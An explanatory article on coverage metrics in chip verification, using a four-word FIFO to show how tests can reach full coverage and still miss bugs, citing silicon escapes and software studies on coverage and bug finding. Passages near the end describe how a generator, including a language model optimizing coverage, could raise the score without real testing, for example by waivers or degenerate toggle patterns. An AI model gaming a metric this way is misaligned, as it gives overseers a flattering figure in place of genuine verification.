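# Coverage closure as a proxy for hardware correctness, and what happens when AI optimizes it

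## What do coverage metrics count, and when is coverage closed?

In chip design, coverage measures how much of a digital circuit a set of tests has exercised. Engineers run these tests in simulation, long before the chip is manufactured. The simulator records which lines of the design's code have executed, which signals have changed value, and which situations on the engineers' own list have occurred, then converts these counts into a percentage. The team calls coverage closed when the percentage reaches an agreed target and they can explain everything still missing, and the design is then much closer to manufacture.

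A chip company that finds a logic error after manufacture may have to pay for another production run, known as a respin, whereas a software company can ship a patch. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants, found that verification took roughly half of project time. Only 5% of the respondents working on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, doubts that any single cause explains the drop. Engineers still do much of the work of raising coverage by hand, so researchers have begun to give it to language models, with the coverage figure as the goal.

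### The parts of a testbench

Engineers simulate register-transfer level (RTL) code, which resembles a computer program and specifies what each register in the circuit will hold after the next clock tick, given the current values of the registers and inputs. A simulator runs this code one clock cycle at a time. The code needs inputs to do anything, so engineers surround it with more code, called the testbench, that supplies them.

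The example here is a first-in first-out buffer, or FIFO, a hardware queue that outputs words in the order they were written. Chips contain many FIFOs, usually where one block produces data at a different pace from the block that consumes it. This one holds up to four words. On each clock cycle, the surrounding circuit can write a word, read a word, do both at once or do neither. The FIFO sends that circuit two signals, "full" and "empty".

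The FIFO is the design under test, and the sequence of inputs that the testbench applies to it is the stimulus. An engineer can write that sequence by hand (a directed test) or write a program that picks operations at random within set rules (a constrained-random test). One seven-cycle directed test starts with an empty buffer, writes for four cycles, reads for one, reads and writes together for one, and idles for one.

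The simulation also needs a checker, which is code that checks whether the FIFO behaved correctly. One common kind, the assertion, is a rule that must hold throughout the simulation, such as that "full" and "empty" are never both on. Another, the scoreboard, compares the words coming out of the FIFO with expected values, which usually come from a separate model of the intended behaviour, called a reference model. For a FIFO, this can be a few lines of software that add to and remove from a list. For harder designs, a team may use existing software. OpenTitan, an open-source project whose security chip ships in Chromebooks, uses third-party C libraries as reference models for some of its cryptographic blocks.

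The coverage tally plays no part in this checking. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) treats "did a state occur" and "was the data correct" as separate claims that need separate measurements. An engineer could delete the FIFO's scoreboard, rerun the seven-cycle test and get the same coverage.

### Why nobody simulates everything

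Teams need coverage figures largely because they can't come close to trying every input in every state of the design, as some arithmetic on the FIFO shows.

If each word is 8 bits wide, the four entries hold 32 bits, which can take 2³² values. The FIFO also records which entry is the oldest (4 possibilities) and how many entries are in use (0 to 4, or 5 possibilities). That makes 20 × 2³², or about 86 billion states. The inputs are 8 bits of data, a write request and a read request, which together have 1,024 combinations in each state. There are therefore about 88 trillion pairs of state and input. A simulator that ran a million cycles a second and never repeated a pair would need 2.8 years to get through them. With 32-bit words, which are ordinary, the number of pairs rises to about 10⁵⁰.

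A modern chip can have hundreds of small buffers like this one, among its other parts. Formal verification is an alternative to simulation in which a tool proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. But *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that formal methods run into the same explosion of states on large designs, and that simulation is still the dominant approach. Simulation only samples a design's behavior, so a team needs some way to decide when it has sampled enough. OpenTitan describes this as a choice between running 1, 10 or 100 tests, and holds that only coverage can settle it.

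### Code coverage

The cheapest kind of coverage comes straight from the RTL. The simulator already knows every line and signal in the design, so it can build the list of things to count without any help. Consider this fragment of the FIFO, which stores a word if a write arrives and there is room:

`if (write && !full) store the word;`

Line coverage (also called statement coverage) counts the lines that have executed at least once. The seven-cycle test covers the storing line in its first cycle, when it stores a word. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Here the condition has to be true at least once and false at least once. The test covers both outcomes, because the condition is false in the idle cycle.

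Condition coverage measures the separate inputs to a decision, and here the definitions begin to differ. Edelman's *COVERGATE*, a tutorial from the tool maker Mentor, counts an input as covered only if it has been able to control the result and the result has been both true and false. By that standard the test covers `write` but not `full`, because no write ever arrives while the buffer is full, and the score is 50%. OpenTitan describes condition coverage as tracking all combinations of the inputs. The test produces three of the four combinations of `write` and `full`, so the score is 75%. Both figures are correct under their own definitions, so a condition coverage percentage means little to a reader who does not know which rule the tool applied.

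Toggle coverage records whether each bit has gone from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. In the seven-cycle test, the "full" signal rises and falls, but the "empty" signal falls after the first write and never rises again because the test stops with three words still in the buffer. OpenTitan considers full toggle coverage of an entire design very difficult and not especially useful, and concentrates on the signals at the boundaries of the design and of the finished blocks inside it.

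Many circuits contain a state machine, which is control logic that moves between a few named states. State-machine coverage counts the states and transitions that the simulation has exercised. If the FIFO's designer had used three control states (empty, partly full, full), the test would visit all three but take only three of the four transitions, again because the buffer never drains.

### Functional coverage

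Code coverage counts only what is in the code. It doesn't track a situation such as a write arriving while the buffer is full unless some line or condition corresponds to it. Functional coverage adds a list of such situations, which engineers write themselves, normally from the specification.

The vocabulary comes from SystemVerilog, the language much of the industry uses to write testbenches. A coverpoint is a quantity that the testbench samples. The engineer defines a bin for each value, or range of values, that they want to see, and the bin counts how many times a sample matches. A bin is hit when its count is above zero. The full set of bins is the coverage model.

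For the FIFO, one coverpoint could be the occupancy, which is the number of words in the buffer at the start of a cycle. It runs from 0 to 4, so it gets 5 bins. Another could be the operation on that cycle, with 4 bins for idle, write, read and both. The seven-cycle test hits all 9 bins, so functional coverage is 100%. The four writes start at occupancies 0, 1, 2 and 3, the read starts at 4, and the last two cycles cover the remaining operations, idle and both. No shorter test could hit them all, because filling the buffer takes four writes and the other three operations need a cycle each.

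A cross counts combinations. Crossing two coverpoints creates a bin for every pairing of their values, so occupancy crossed with operation gives 5 × 4 = 20 bins. The same test fills them like this:

| Occupancy at start of cycle | Idle | Write | Read | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty) | – | cycle 1 | – | – |
| 1 | – | cycle 2 | – | – |
| 2 | – | cycle 3 | – | – |
| 3 | cycle 7 | cycle 4 | – | cycle 6 |
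| 4 (full) | – | – | cycle 5 | – |

The test fills seven of the 20 bins, or 35%. This differs from the earlier figure only because the engineer is now counting pairs; the test and the design are the same. The 13 empty bins include reading from an empty buffer and writing to a full one, which an experienced engineer would try first. The test would miss a fault confined to any one of the 13. OpenTitan explains the purpose of a cross with nearly the same case, in which a FIFO's full signal and write enable are both on at once.

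Crossing variables multiplies their bin counts, so engineers cannot cross everything. Edelman calls the oversized cross the most common mistake in functional coverage and gives the example of a cross between two 32-bit variables, which would need 2⁶⁴ bins, more than any simulation could fill. A workable coverage model leaves nearly everything out, and writing one is skilled work. For example, a commercial model for AXI4, a widely used on-chip bus, has 91 coverpoints and 51 crosses in more than 5,000 lines of code.

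Even the 20-bin cross leaves out the data and which entry is the oldest. The 88 trillion pairs of state and input are divided among 20 cells, an average of about 4.4 trillion per cell, and a cell counts as hit as soon as one of its pairs occurs. That is reasonable if the FIFO behaves the same way for every pair in a cell, as a well-made FIFO should. The coverage model is built on that assumption, and hitting all 20 cells does not test it.

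### Assertion coverage

The term "assertion coverage" has two meanings, and they are far enough apart to cause real confusion.

In the more common sense, assertion coverage is the share of assertions that the tests have triggered. OpenTitan's *Available Data*, a guide to the project's public dashboard, defines the assertion figure there this way. The number is useful because many assertions have the form "if this happens, then that must follow", and an assertion whose "if" never comes true passes every test without checking anything. For example, the rule that a write to a full FIFO, with no read, must leave the contents unchanged passes in the seven-cycle test, but such a write never occurs in that test.

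Other engineers use the term for how much of the design the assertions check. A design can score perfectly in the triggering sense with a few assertions that check only a small part of the logic. One way to estimate how much they check is the cone of influence, meaning all the logic that can affect the signals an assertion mentions. The rule that "full" and "empty" are never both on has the FIFO's occupancy counter in its cone. The storage for the words is outside the cone, so the rule would still hold if the FIFO scrambled every word. OpenTitan's *Signoff Checklist* sets separate cone-of-influence targets for blocks that the project verifies formally, 75% at an intermediate stage and 100% at the last.

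### The closure loop

Teams almost never reach their coverage target with the first batch of tests, so they work in a loop. It starts with a test plan drawn from the specification. The team writes constrained-random tests and runs each one many times with different random seeds; OpenTitan runs every such test with 100 seeds a night. The team then merges the results, counting a bin as hit if any run hit it. As long as the design and the list of bins stay the same, the merged figure cannot fall. *Spec2Cov* (Lowe, Hilaneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this loop with a language model in place of the engineer.

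Random tests do well at first. If the four FIFO operations are equally likely on every cycle, the buffer first becomes full after 30 to 40 cycles on average, and a few hundred cycles will very probably fill the whole cross. But the time needed grows with the square of the depth. With the same random stimulus, a FIFO with 1,024 entries takes about two million cycles to fill, because reads remove entries almost as fast as writes add them. Verification engineers complain about this plateau, and running more of the same simulations is a poor way to get past it. They usually change the constraints instead. If writes make up half of the cycles and reads a quarter, the large FIFO fills in about 4,000 cycles.

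The engineer then inspects the remaining uncovered bins one by one. Some need a directed test aimed at one situation. Vedantam's base test for an asynchronous FIFO, one whose two ends run on different clocks, hit 33 of 36 bins. The last three needed their own tests, which a language model wrote. How long this phase lasts depends heavily on the design and on what is being counted. Lowe and colleagues' system covered every line of a 94-line FIFO in its first round, but had reached only 49% coverage on a 4,492-line memory-card controller after twenty rounds.

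Other gaps have no test that could fill them. The FIFO's occupancy counter needs three bits to represent the number 4, and three bits can also represent 5, 6 and 7. A tool left to create the bins by itself would make eight, of which a correct FIFO can only ever hit five, so coverage would stick at 62.5% whatever the stimulus. The engineer takes the other three out of the count, and this is a waiver. (A careful engineer might go further. SystemVerilog, as the documentation of the Python library cocotb-coverage explains, has bins to ignore and also illegal bins, which raise an error when hit, and an occupancy of 5 in a four-entry buffer surely deserves an error.)

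Closure normally requires waivers, which exclude items from the coverage count. OpenTitan finds that ordinary tests easily reach 90% and that much of the remainder may be unreachable code. A formal tool can identify such code automatically, though the one OpenTitan uses does not work on functional or assertion coverage. The project requires a written reason and a designer's signature for every exclusion. Besides unreachable code, it allows teams to exclude features the chip does not support, items covered by another testbench, and items that are prohibitively hard to hit and that the team judges to be low risk. A final figure of 100% therefore covers only what the team left in the count. This is harmless if the team's judgements were good, but it also means the figure can be raised by excluding items without testing anything.

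### Sign-off

The loop stops at a threshold that varies between projects. OpenTitan requires 90% code coverage and 70% functional coverage before a block can enter an intermediate stage of verification, and 100% of both before it can enter the last. *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead* (Chattar, 2020) gives the targets at Arm, a processor designer, as 95% for line, branch and toggle coverage and the high 90s for conditions and state machines. Arm also requires an explanation for every gap in code coverage. For functional coverage, it sorts the bins into tiers and requires the first tier to be complete.

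Coverage is never the only condition for sign-off. Before its last sign-off, an OpenTitan block must also pass all of its nightly tests for at least a week and have no open issues. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist*, which covers a block that computes cryptographic authentication codes, marks 100% code coverage, 100% functional coverage and dozens of other items as "Done", and dates the verification sign-off 3 April 2025.

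Still, coverage tends to carry more weight than the alternatives. In *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, Wood (2020) presented a sign-off certificate template for the chip company Graphcore. On it, the team reports whether functional coverage is at 100% and whether it has run mutation testing, which plants small deliberate faults in the design to see if the tests detect them. The mutation testing question is marked "Not gating", so a team can answer no and still sign off.

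Before manufacture, managers want to know whether any serious bugs remain, but nobody can measure that directly. Synopsys' *Accelerating Coverage Closure with AI-Based Verification Space Optimization* describes coverage as "often regarded as a proxy for finding bugs", that is, a measurable substitute for the thing people care about. Tests cannot reveal a bug in logic they never exercise, so low coverage is a good reason to keep testing. High coverage is a weaker reason to stop, because, as Synopsys acknowledges, the effect of a bug still has to reach a point where a checker can catch it. A sign-off threshold also gives people a coverage number to aim for, and under Goodhart's law a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

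## How can a design with full coverage still contain bugs?

To expose a bug, a test has to exercise the faulty logic while the design is in a state that triggers the fault and produces a wrong value. That value then has to propagate to a signal that the testbench monitors, and a checker has to detect it and report a failure. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the test passes and the bug stays in the design.

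The usual coverage metrics measure only how well tests exercise a design, and do so imperfectly. In *Mutation Analysis with Coverage Discounting*, Lisherness, Lesperance and Cheng counted how many faults a testbench misses at each stage of detection. They used a UART, a circuit that sends and receives data one bit at a time, and a commercial testbench that hit 842 of its 846 functional coverage bins. A mutation testing tool made 1,588 faulty copies of the design and set aside 309 as untestable or uninteresting. The testbench caught the fault in 1,133 of the remaining 1,279.

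That leaves 146 faults that the testbench missed. At 99% coverage, the tests had activated all but 7 of them. Of those they activated, 106 changed a value but the error never reached the outputs, and 33 reached the outputs while every check still passed. Some of the 146 may be harmless, because some faults change a signal only when nothing is using it. A weaker testbench for an open-source processor, which hit 44% of its bins, failed to activate 1,188 faults and missed another 3,908 that it did activate.

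### A bug in the FIFO

The four-word FIFO can show how this happens. Let its specification say that a write to a full buffer succeeds if a read happens in the same cycle, since the read frees an entry. The correct line of code is then:

`if (write && (!full || read)) store the word;`

The designer overlooks this rule and writes the simpler line from earlier:

`if (write && !full) store the word;`

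If the buffer is full when the surrounding circuit reads and writes at the same time, this FIFO correctly outputs its oldest word but drops the new one. It behaves correctly in every other case.

A twelve-cycle test starts with an empty buffer. It writes five times, reads once, reads and writes together once, idles once, and reads four more times. The fifth write arrives when the buffer is full and the last read when it is empty, and the FIFO correctly ignores both. The simultaneous read and write happens when the buffer holds three words, so the FIFO handles it correctly.

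This test fully covers the faulty line without triggering the bug. The line stores a word in the first cycle, which completes line coverage. The condition is true in that cycle and false in the fifth, which completes branch coverage. All four combinations of `write` and `full` occur, so condition coverage is also 100%, by both OpenTitan's definition and Edelman's stricter one. The line that handles reads is fully covered too, and a control state machine with the states empty, partly full and full would take all four of its transitions.

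A code coverage tool builds its list from the code. The designer left the `read` term out of the line, a mistake engineers call a fault of omission, so the coverage report has no entry for it.

The bug raises the score from 75% to 100%. On the correct line, the condition has three inputs and therefore eight combinations, and the same twelve cycles produce six of them. One of the missing two is a simultaneous read and write on a full buffer. An engineer with the correct design would see that gap and write a test for it, but the buggy design's score would give no reason to add one.

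Someone who reads the code with the specification open could notice the missing term, and a formal proof of the rule would fail. Both methods find many issues in practice. OpenHW Foundation's *Verification* lists 47 RTL issues for the first frozen version of CV32E40P, an open-source processor core. Engineers found 18 through simulation, 13 by reading the code and 13 through formal verification. The list does not show how many of the 26 issues found by code reading or formal verification would have escaped a simulation campaign with full coverage.

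### What functional coverage adds

Functional coverage comes from the specification, so in principle it can include a case that the designer forgot, depending on how the bins are defined. The twelve-cycle test fills all nine separate bins for occupancy and operation, because the buffer is full at one point and a simultaneous read and write happens at another. Those bins don't require a simultaneous read and write while the buffer is full.

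The 20-cell cross of occupancy and operation requires the case that triggers the bug, a simultaneous read and write when the FIFO holds four words. The twelve-cycle test hits 12 cells and misses eight, including that one. But a slightly different cross would not have helped. OpenTitan's own example crosses the full signal with the write request, and the test's fifth cycle fills that bin with a write alone, which the buggy FIFO handles correctly.

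An engineer who sees the empty cell can fill it with a five-cycle test that writes four words, then reads and writes in the same cycle. This triggers the bug. The FIFO outputs the first word but loses the fifth, leaving three words in the buffer instead of four. The simulator marks the cell as hit.

If the testbench has no scoreboard, the test passes. It also passes if the scoreboard compares only the words coming out, because the one word that came out was correct. The next three reads would also return the correct words, so the scoreboard wouldn't detect the missing word until the read after those. An error reaches an output much earlier, when the "full" signal turns off in the cycle after the lost write instead of staying on. A checker that compared this signal with a reference model would catch the bug immediately. So the same stimulus, with the same coverage, can expose the bug or miss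 it depending on which signals the checkers compare and how long the test runs.

The UART that Lisherness and colleagues studied has a loopback mode, which feeds the data it sends back into its own receiver. Three tests written specifically for this mode switched it on, wrote data and read data back, which filled the relevant bins. But neither the tests nor the checkers compared the data read with the data written, so these tests would have passed on a UART with no loopback.

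### How coverage models miss cases

A better coverage model would have included the FIFO's dangerous cell from the start, but writing such a model is hard even for careful engineers.

Size is one difficulty with crosses. Adding the identity of the oldest entry to the FIFO's cross increases it from 20 cells to 80, and also adding the operation on the previous cycle increases it to 320. Engineers must choose what to cross and work out which of the resulting combinations can happen.

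*Tackling Missing Bins*, by Lee, George and colleagues, describes an example from Samsung involving a cache manager, which keeps track of data held in fast temporary storage. The state of each cache entry has ten bits, which allows 1,024 combinations, and the team had to define two crosses of this size. The design documents specified which bits each command would set or clear, but not which combinations could result, so the engineers had to judge which of the 2,048 cells were possible. They began with 600 possible cells and ended with 393.

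The team found 36 "missing bins", combinations that they had ruled out but that occurred in simulation. Seven RTL bugs were related to these bins. The testbench caught the combinations by comparing every sampled state with the engineers' exclusion rules and reporting an error when an excluded state occurred. Without that comparison, the simulator would have ignored the excluded states, and the team could have reached 100% coverage without looking at them.

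However, the method can flag an excluded state only if a test happens to produce it. The Samsung team stopped when coverage was at 100% and no more missing bins appeared, and treated the final list as the ideal one. That list would still lack any legal state that the engineers had excluded and no test had reached.

More simulation does nothing to correct a misreading of the specification. An engineer who believes that a full FIFO rejects every write has no reason to distinguish writes that come with a read from writes that don't, so they might define a single bin for "write while full". If the design and the reference model both contain the same mistake, the tests will pass and the bin will be covered even though the design violates the specification.

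Engineers sometimes misread specifications, even after the design is already right. RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor accepts, reserves some instruction codes that a processor must treat as illegal. YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* mentions designers who fixed their handling of such codes and later reversed the change because someone misread the standard and mistook the fix for a bug.

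The manual used to write a coverage model can also be misleading. When OpenHW's engineers formally verified a later version of CV32E40P, they recorded 30 issues, 12 of which were descriptions in the user manual that could lead a reader to misinterpret an instruction. They resolved these before freezing the design. Anyone who had written bins from the earlier manual could have built the wrong meaning into the coverage model, and reaching full coverage would not have revealed the mistake.

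### Bugs that reached silicon

In *Never too late with formal*, Jain, Gupta and colleagues describe an Intel bug that closely resembles the one in the FIFO. It was in a bridge, a block that passed messages between a set of registers and other parts of a chip. Each message began with a header word, and some then carried data. The bridge was supposed to recognise certain responses by a pattern in the header, but its code didn't check that a word was a header, so it looked for the pattern in every word. When the data in a message happened to match, the bridge sent a fake response, which corrupted the contents of a register. Intel's engineers saw the failure only once they had the manufactured chip.

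The pattern fixes 24 of the 32 bits in a word, so a random data word would match about once in 17 million tries. Ordinary messages would exercise both outcomes of the comparison almost immediately, so line and branch coverage would have shown no gap. A bin for "data word that looks like a response header" would have shown that this case was untested, but an engineer would have had to suspect the mistake already to write that bin.

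A second Intel bug caused a scheduler to overwrite the data of a transaction that was waiting to be replayed. The transaction was waiting because the one before it had not yet left the block, and the overwrite happened only if a third transaction arrived just as the stages of several pipelines lined up in a particular way. Jain and colleagues spent about 300 person-hours reproducing the bug with formal tools, even though they already knew what they were looking for.

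*Formal Verification Experiences* (Handover, Ayari and Yeung) describes a silicon bug that illustrates the difference between separate bins and a cross. A memory controller sometimes reordered reads and writes so that a read returned old data. After the failure appeared in the lab, the team added cover properties to the simulation. Like bins, these record whether a chosen situation ever occurs. The simulation triggered individual events that contributed to the bug, but never the combination.

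The real chip took between two and eight hours, on average, to fail. If it ran at 1 GHz, two hours would be 7.2 trillion clock cycles, and a simulator running a million cycles a second would need nearly three months to cover them. A formal tool did find the combination after the team gave it a starting state close to the failure. It also found other ways to reach the same problem.

Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip company, had a similar experience with a DDR3 memory controller. A certain sequence of writes to particular locations broke a timing rule in the DDR3 standard. *Every Cloud*, by Hsieh, Li and Eslinger, reports that the company had not used formal verification on that chip and began to consider it because of the bug.

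The cases from Jain and colleagues and Handover and colleagues show that bugs of the kinds described here get through verification at large companies. Neither group gives coverage figures at sign-off, so the cases do not show a bug getting through with every bin hit. Direct testimony on that point is thinner. *Bug Escapes And The Definition Of Done*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that also promotes a product from the verification company Vtool, says that in its author's experience "quite a lot" of faulty first chips had 100% code and functional coverage, but it gives no count.

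Survey data can't easily fill the gap. Siemens found in one industry survey that projects without serious bug escapes were more likely to have adopted verification techniques, but it could not measure how well each project had applied them. A project that used functional coverage may still have had a poor coverage model. It seems very likely that bugs do survive full coverage, since an example is easy to construct and the silicon bugs closely resemble it, but how often this happens is unknown.

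### Observability-based coverage

In 1996 Devadas, Ghosh and Keutzer proposed building propagation into code coverage by counting a statement only if an error there would have reached an output during the test. Fallah, Devadas and Keutzer described a more efficient way to compute this coverage in *OCCOM* (1998).

The tool first attaches a tag to the value that a statement assigns. The tag represents a possible error that makes the value either too high or too low. The simulator continues with the ordinary values, and rules determine whether each later operation passes the tag on. An adder passes a tag from its input to its output, because a wrong input makes the sum wrong. An AND gate passes it only when the other input is 1, because a 0 would force the output to 0. If the tag reaches an output of the design, the tool counts the statement as covered.

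Doing all of this during simulation is slow, so Fallah and colleagues split the work in two. An ordinary simulator first runs a modified copy of the design that records the necessary information, then a separate program follows the tags through a graph of the code. Engineers could thus use existing commercial simulators for the most time-consuming part.

If a test writes one word to the FIFO and never reads it, line coverage still counts the line that stores the word. Observability-based coverage would not, because an error in the stored word would stay in the buffer. The engineer would have to add a read to cover the line. This is an improvement because it removes credit for logic that ran without any visible effect.

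It would not have found the FIFO's bug. In the twelve-cycle test, every word the buffer stores eventually comes out again, so the storing line counts as observed. The tool cannot tag the missing `read` term because there is no assigned value to tag. The tags are also only a rough stand-in for real errors. They have a direction but no size, so a specific error might cancel out or disappear where the rules predict that it would get through.

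Lisherness and colleagues object that metrics of this kind measure whether an error could reach a checker, but not whether the checker would detect it. In the UART's loopback tests, for example, the data came back out, so an error in it would have been observable, but nobody had written the comparison. They also see no clear way to extend the idea from statements to functional coverage, which tracks situations that an engineer has described and so has no statement to tag.

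The table sets out what each kind of coverage can establish about a bug.

| Kind of coverage | Did the test reach the trigger? | Could the error reach an output? | Would a checker detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, branch, toggle, state machine | Shows that the code ran, but not that the triggering state occurred | Not measured | Not measured |
| Condition | Only if the code contains the relevant term | Not measured | Not measured |
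| Functional | Only if a bin isolates the triggering case | Not measured | Not measured |
| Assertion (share triggered) | Only if the assertion's "if" matches the trigger | Not measured | Shows that a check ran, but not that it would catch this error |
| Observability-based | As for line coverage | Estimated | Not measured |

### Two statements from Synopsys

Synopsys, which sells tools for raising coverage, has published contradictory claims about what full coverage means. In *How Qualcomm Accelerated Coverage Closure with AI-Driven Verification*, a post on the company's blog, Ganai and Chen (2023) wrote that with 100% coverage "you can be assured you've found all the design bugs". The Synopsys white paper on coverage closure says that coverage does not guarantee that all bugs have been found.

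A design with full coverage can contain bugs even if the list of bins is perfect. In the FIFO example, the 20-cell cross contains exactly the right bin for the bug, but a test can hit all 20 cells and still pass if nothing compares the data or the "full" signal with the correct values. In the blog post, Ganai and Chen may have meant only that full coverage would be enough with a perfect list of bins, since their next sentences ask how engineers can know what to put in the coverage definition and whether they set the right goals. The FIFO example contradicts even this weaker claim and supports the white paper.

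Missing coverage does support a firm conclusion. The white paper says that "if you haven't exercised it, you haven't verified it," although a formal proof may still have covered it. An empty bin is therefore more informative than a full one, because it identifies a specific place where the tests could not have found a bug. OpenHW's engineers used coverage this way on the later version of CV32E40P. Of the 20 RTL bugs they credit to simulation, two were missing or unreachable default cases, which they found by reviewing the holes in code coverage.

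## Why might coverage predict bugs only until it becomes the target?

If a bin is empty, the tests could not have found a bug there, so tests that fill more bins should find more bugs. Researchers have checked this mainly on software, and it usually holds. But in most of their experiments, coverage rose because a person or a program was testing more. A generator optimized for coverage may be able to raise it without testing much more.

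### Coverage and bugs in software

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it a stream of randomly mutated inputs. Many runs find no bugs, so researchers often compare fuzzers by how much code they cover. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) checked whether coverage is a fair substitute for finding bugs. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs, with 20 runs of 23 hours for each pairing, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Removing duplicates left 235 distinct bugs, all of them real ones from the programs' past.

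Coverage and the number of bugs found rose together during the runs. The average rank correlation between them was 0.91, where 1 would mean they always rise in the same order. But both figures are running totals that cannot fall during a run, so they would correlate strongly even if they had little to do with each other.

A stricter comparison is to rank the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, and the correlation between those two rankings was only 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs on about 11% of programs. This may be partly because, in the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers covered most of the branches they would ever reach, and after that a small gain in coverage went with a large gain in bugs found.

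Four years later, Böhme helped revise this result. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that the bug counts were unreliable, since bugs are rare and a fuzzer can do well on one program and badly on the next. They split the programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the two rankings. The coverage rankings agreed well (0.84) and the bug rankings poorly (0.37). Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half (0.63) better than bug counts did. On Magma, a separate benchmark with 138 known bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted about equally well (0.61 and 0.60). Noise in the bug counts therefore probably caused much of the disagreement in the 2022 study, and coverage looks like a good way to compare fuzzers.

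### The effect of test-suite size

Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more bugs, so the correlation between coverage and bug finding might only reflect size. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of size on five Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 test suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, by drawing at random from the developers' tests. They then used mutation testing to measure the share of planted faults that each suite detected.

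The rank correlation between coverage and this mutation score was between 0.79 and 0.95 when suites of all sizes were pooled. Among suites of the same size it was generally low to moderate, though the drop varied a lot. In Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Measuring coverage by branches or conditions instead of lines made little difference.

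Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how thoroughly each suite tested the code it reached, by counting only the planted faults in lines that the suite ran. For the HSQLDB database, thoroughness tended to fall as coverage rose (correlation −0.35), because the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code without detecting many of the faults in it. They advise developers to use coverage to find under-tested code but not as a quality target.

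*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) objects to comparing test suites of a fixed size, although Holmes is an author of both papers. Size and coverage are closely tied, so holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage, and the correlation between coverage and fault detection must shrink even if coverage matters. Developers also don't write tests by drawing a set number from a pool.

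Studies that follow one bug at a time can also make a strong relationship look weaker than it is. A suite either detects a given bug or misses it, and the correlation between this yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't exceed about 0.8. If 90% of the suites detect the bug, the maximum is 0.58, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. This matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many faults that each suite detected.

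Chen and colleagues ran their own comparison on 231 real bugs in Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept only those that added coverage. On average, the resulting suites detected more bugs than random suites of the same size, which supports using coverage to choose the next test. But when the researchers took suites that detected a bug and cut them down to the tests needed for full coverage, many no longer detected it. Most suites cut down by mutation score still detected the bug. Some tests that added no coverage had been detecting bugs, which counts against using coverage to decide when to stop adding tests.

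The fuzzer results also show that a correlation can survive some optimization. Many fuzzers already use coverage as feedback, keeping an input for further mutation if it reaches new code, and experiments can measure how much this guidance helps by switching it on and off. However, a fuzzer keeps running after coverage levels off. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%, so a team that stopped at 90% would have missed those bugs.

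### Evidence from hardware

Hardware researchers have much less data of this kind. *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) surveys hardware fuzzers, many of which run random instruction sequences on a simulated processor and compare the results with a reference model. It states that higher coverage does not necessarily go with better bug detection. But it doesn't calculate a correlation, which would be difficult to do from the papers it reviews.

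The papers define and report coverage differently. ChatFuzz's developers reported that their fuzzer reached 97% condition coverage in 49 minutes, while an older one, TheHuzz, reached 75% in 30 hours. Murali and colleagues say that such comparisons are hard to validate without common definitions. TheHuzz is also not public, so other groups have had to rebuild it. One bug in CVA6, an open-source processor core, let it execute some illegal instructions. The original TheHuzz needed 1.8 million tests to find this bug, whereas one group's rebuilt version needed 93 and another's needed 1,480. These versions of supposedly the same tool therefore differ by far more than most effects a researcher would want to measure.

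*The Emergence of Hardware Fuzzing* (2024) concludes that a fuzzer's ability to detect a vulnerability also depends heavily on the coverage metric that guides it. For example, RFuzz tracks the signals that control multiplexers (switches that select one of several inputs). According to Murali and colleagues, RFuzz misses bugs in state-machine transitions that fuzzers with other metrics can find. *SimFuzz* (2026), which presents another processor fuzzer, leaves to future work a systematic study of whether these metrics are valid.

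The case for a correlation in hardware thus relies on software studies, which measured only code coverage and tested nothing like the lists of functional bins that hardware engineers write by hand.

### Four ways the correlation can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect coverage, and several can operate at once.

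The regressional form needs only random error. If a metric equals the goal plus some error, then choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a team generates 50 test suites from different random seeds and keeps the one with the highest coverage. Part of its lead will come from bins that hide no bugs. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the expected lead in quality is the lead in the score multiplied by

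variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error).

With equal variances, half of the lead is real. The score flatters the winning suite, but that suite is still the team's best choice.

This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normal. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so the highest-scoring candidates tend to be worse than those scoring slightly lower. A coverage percentage can't exceed 100, so this result does not apply directly here, but it shows that picking the top score is not always safe.

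In the extremal form, optimization pushes the metric beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating outside data rather than interpolating within it. In the FIFO's storage, for example, ordinary data eventually toggles most of the bits, and varied data is also good at exposing wiring mistakes. A generator that maximized toggles per write would fill all four entries with words of all zeros, then refill them with words of all ones, and keep alternating. The storage would soon reach full toggle coverage, but every bit in a word would always equal its neighbours, so the test would pass even if the designer had swapped two data wires.

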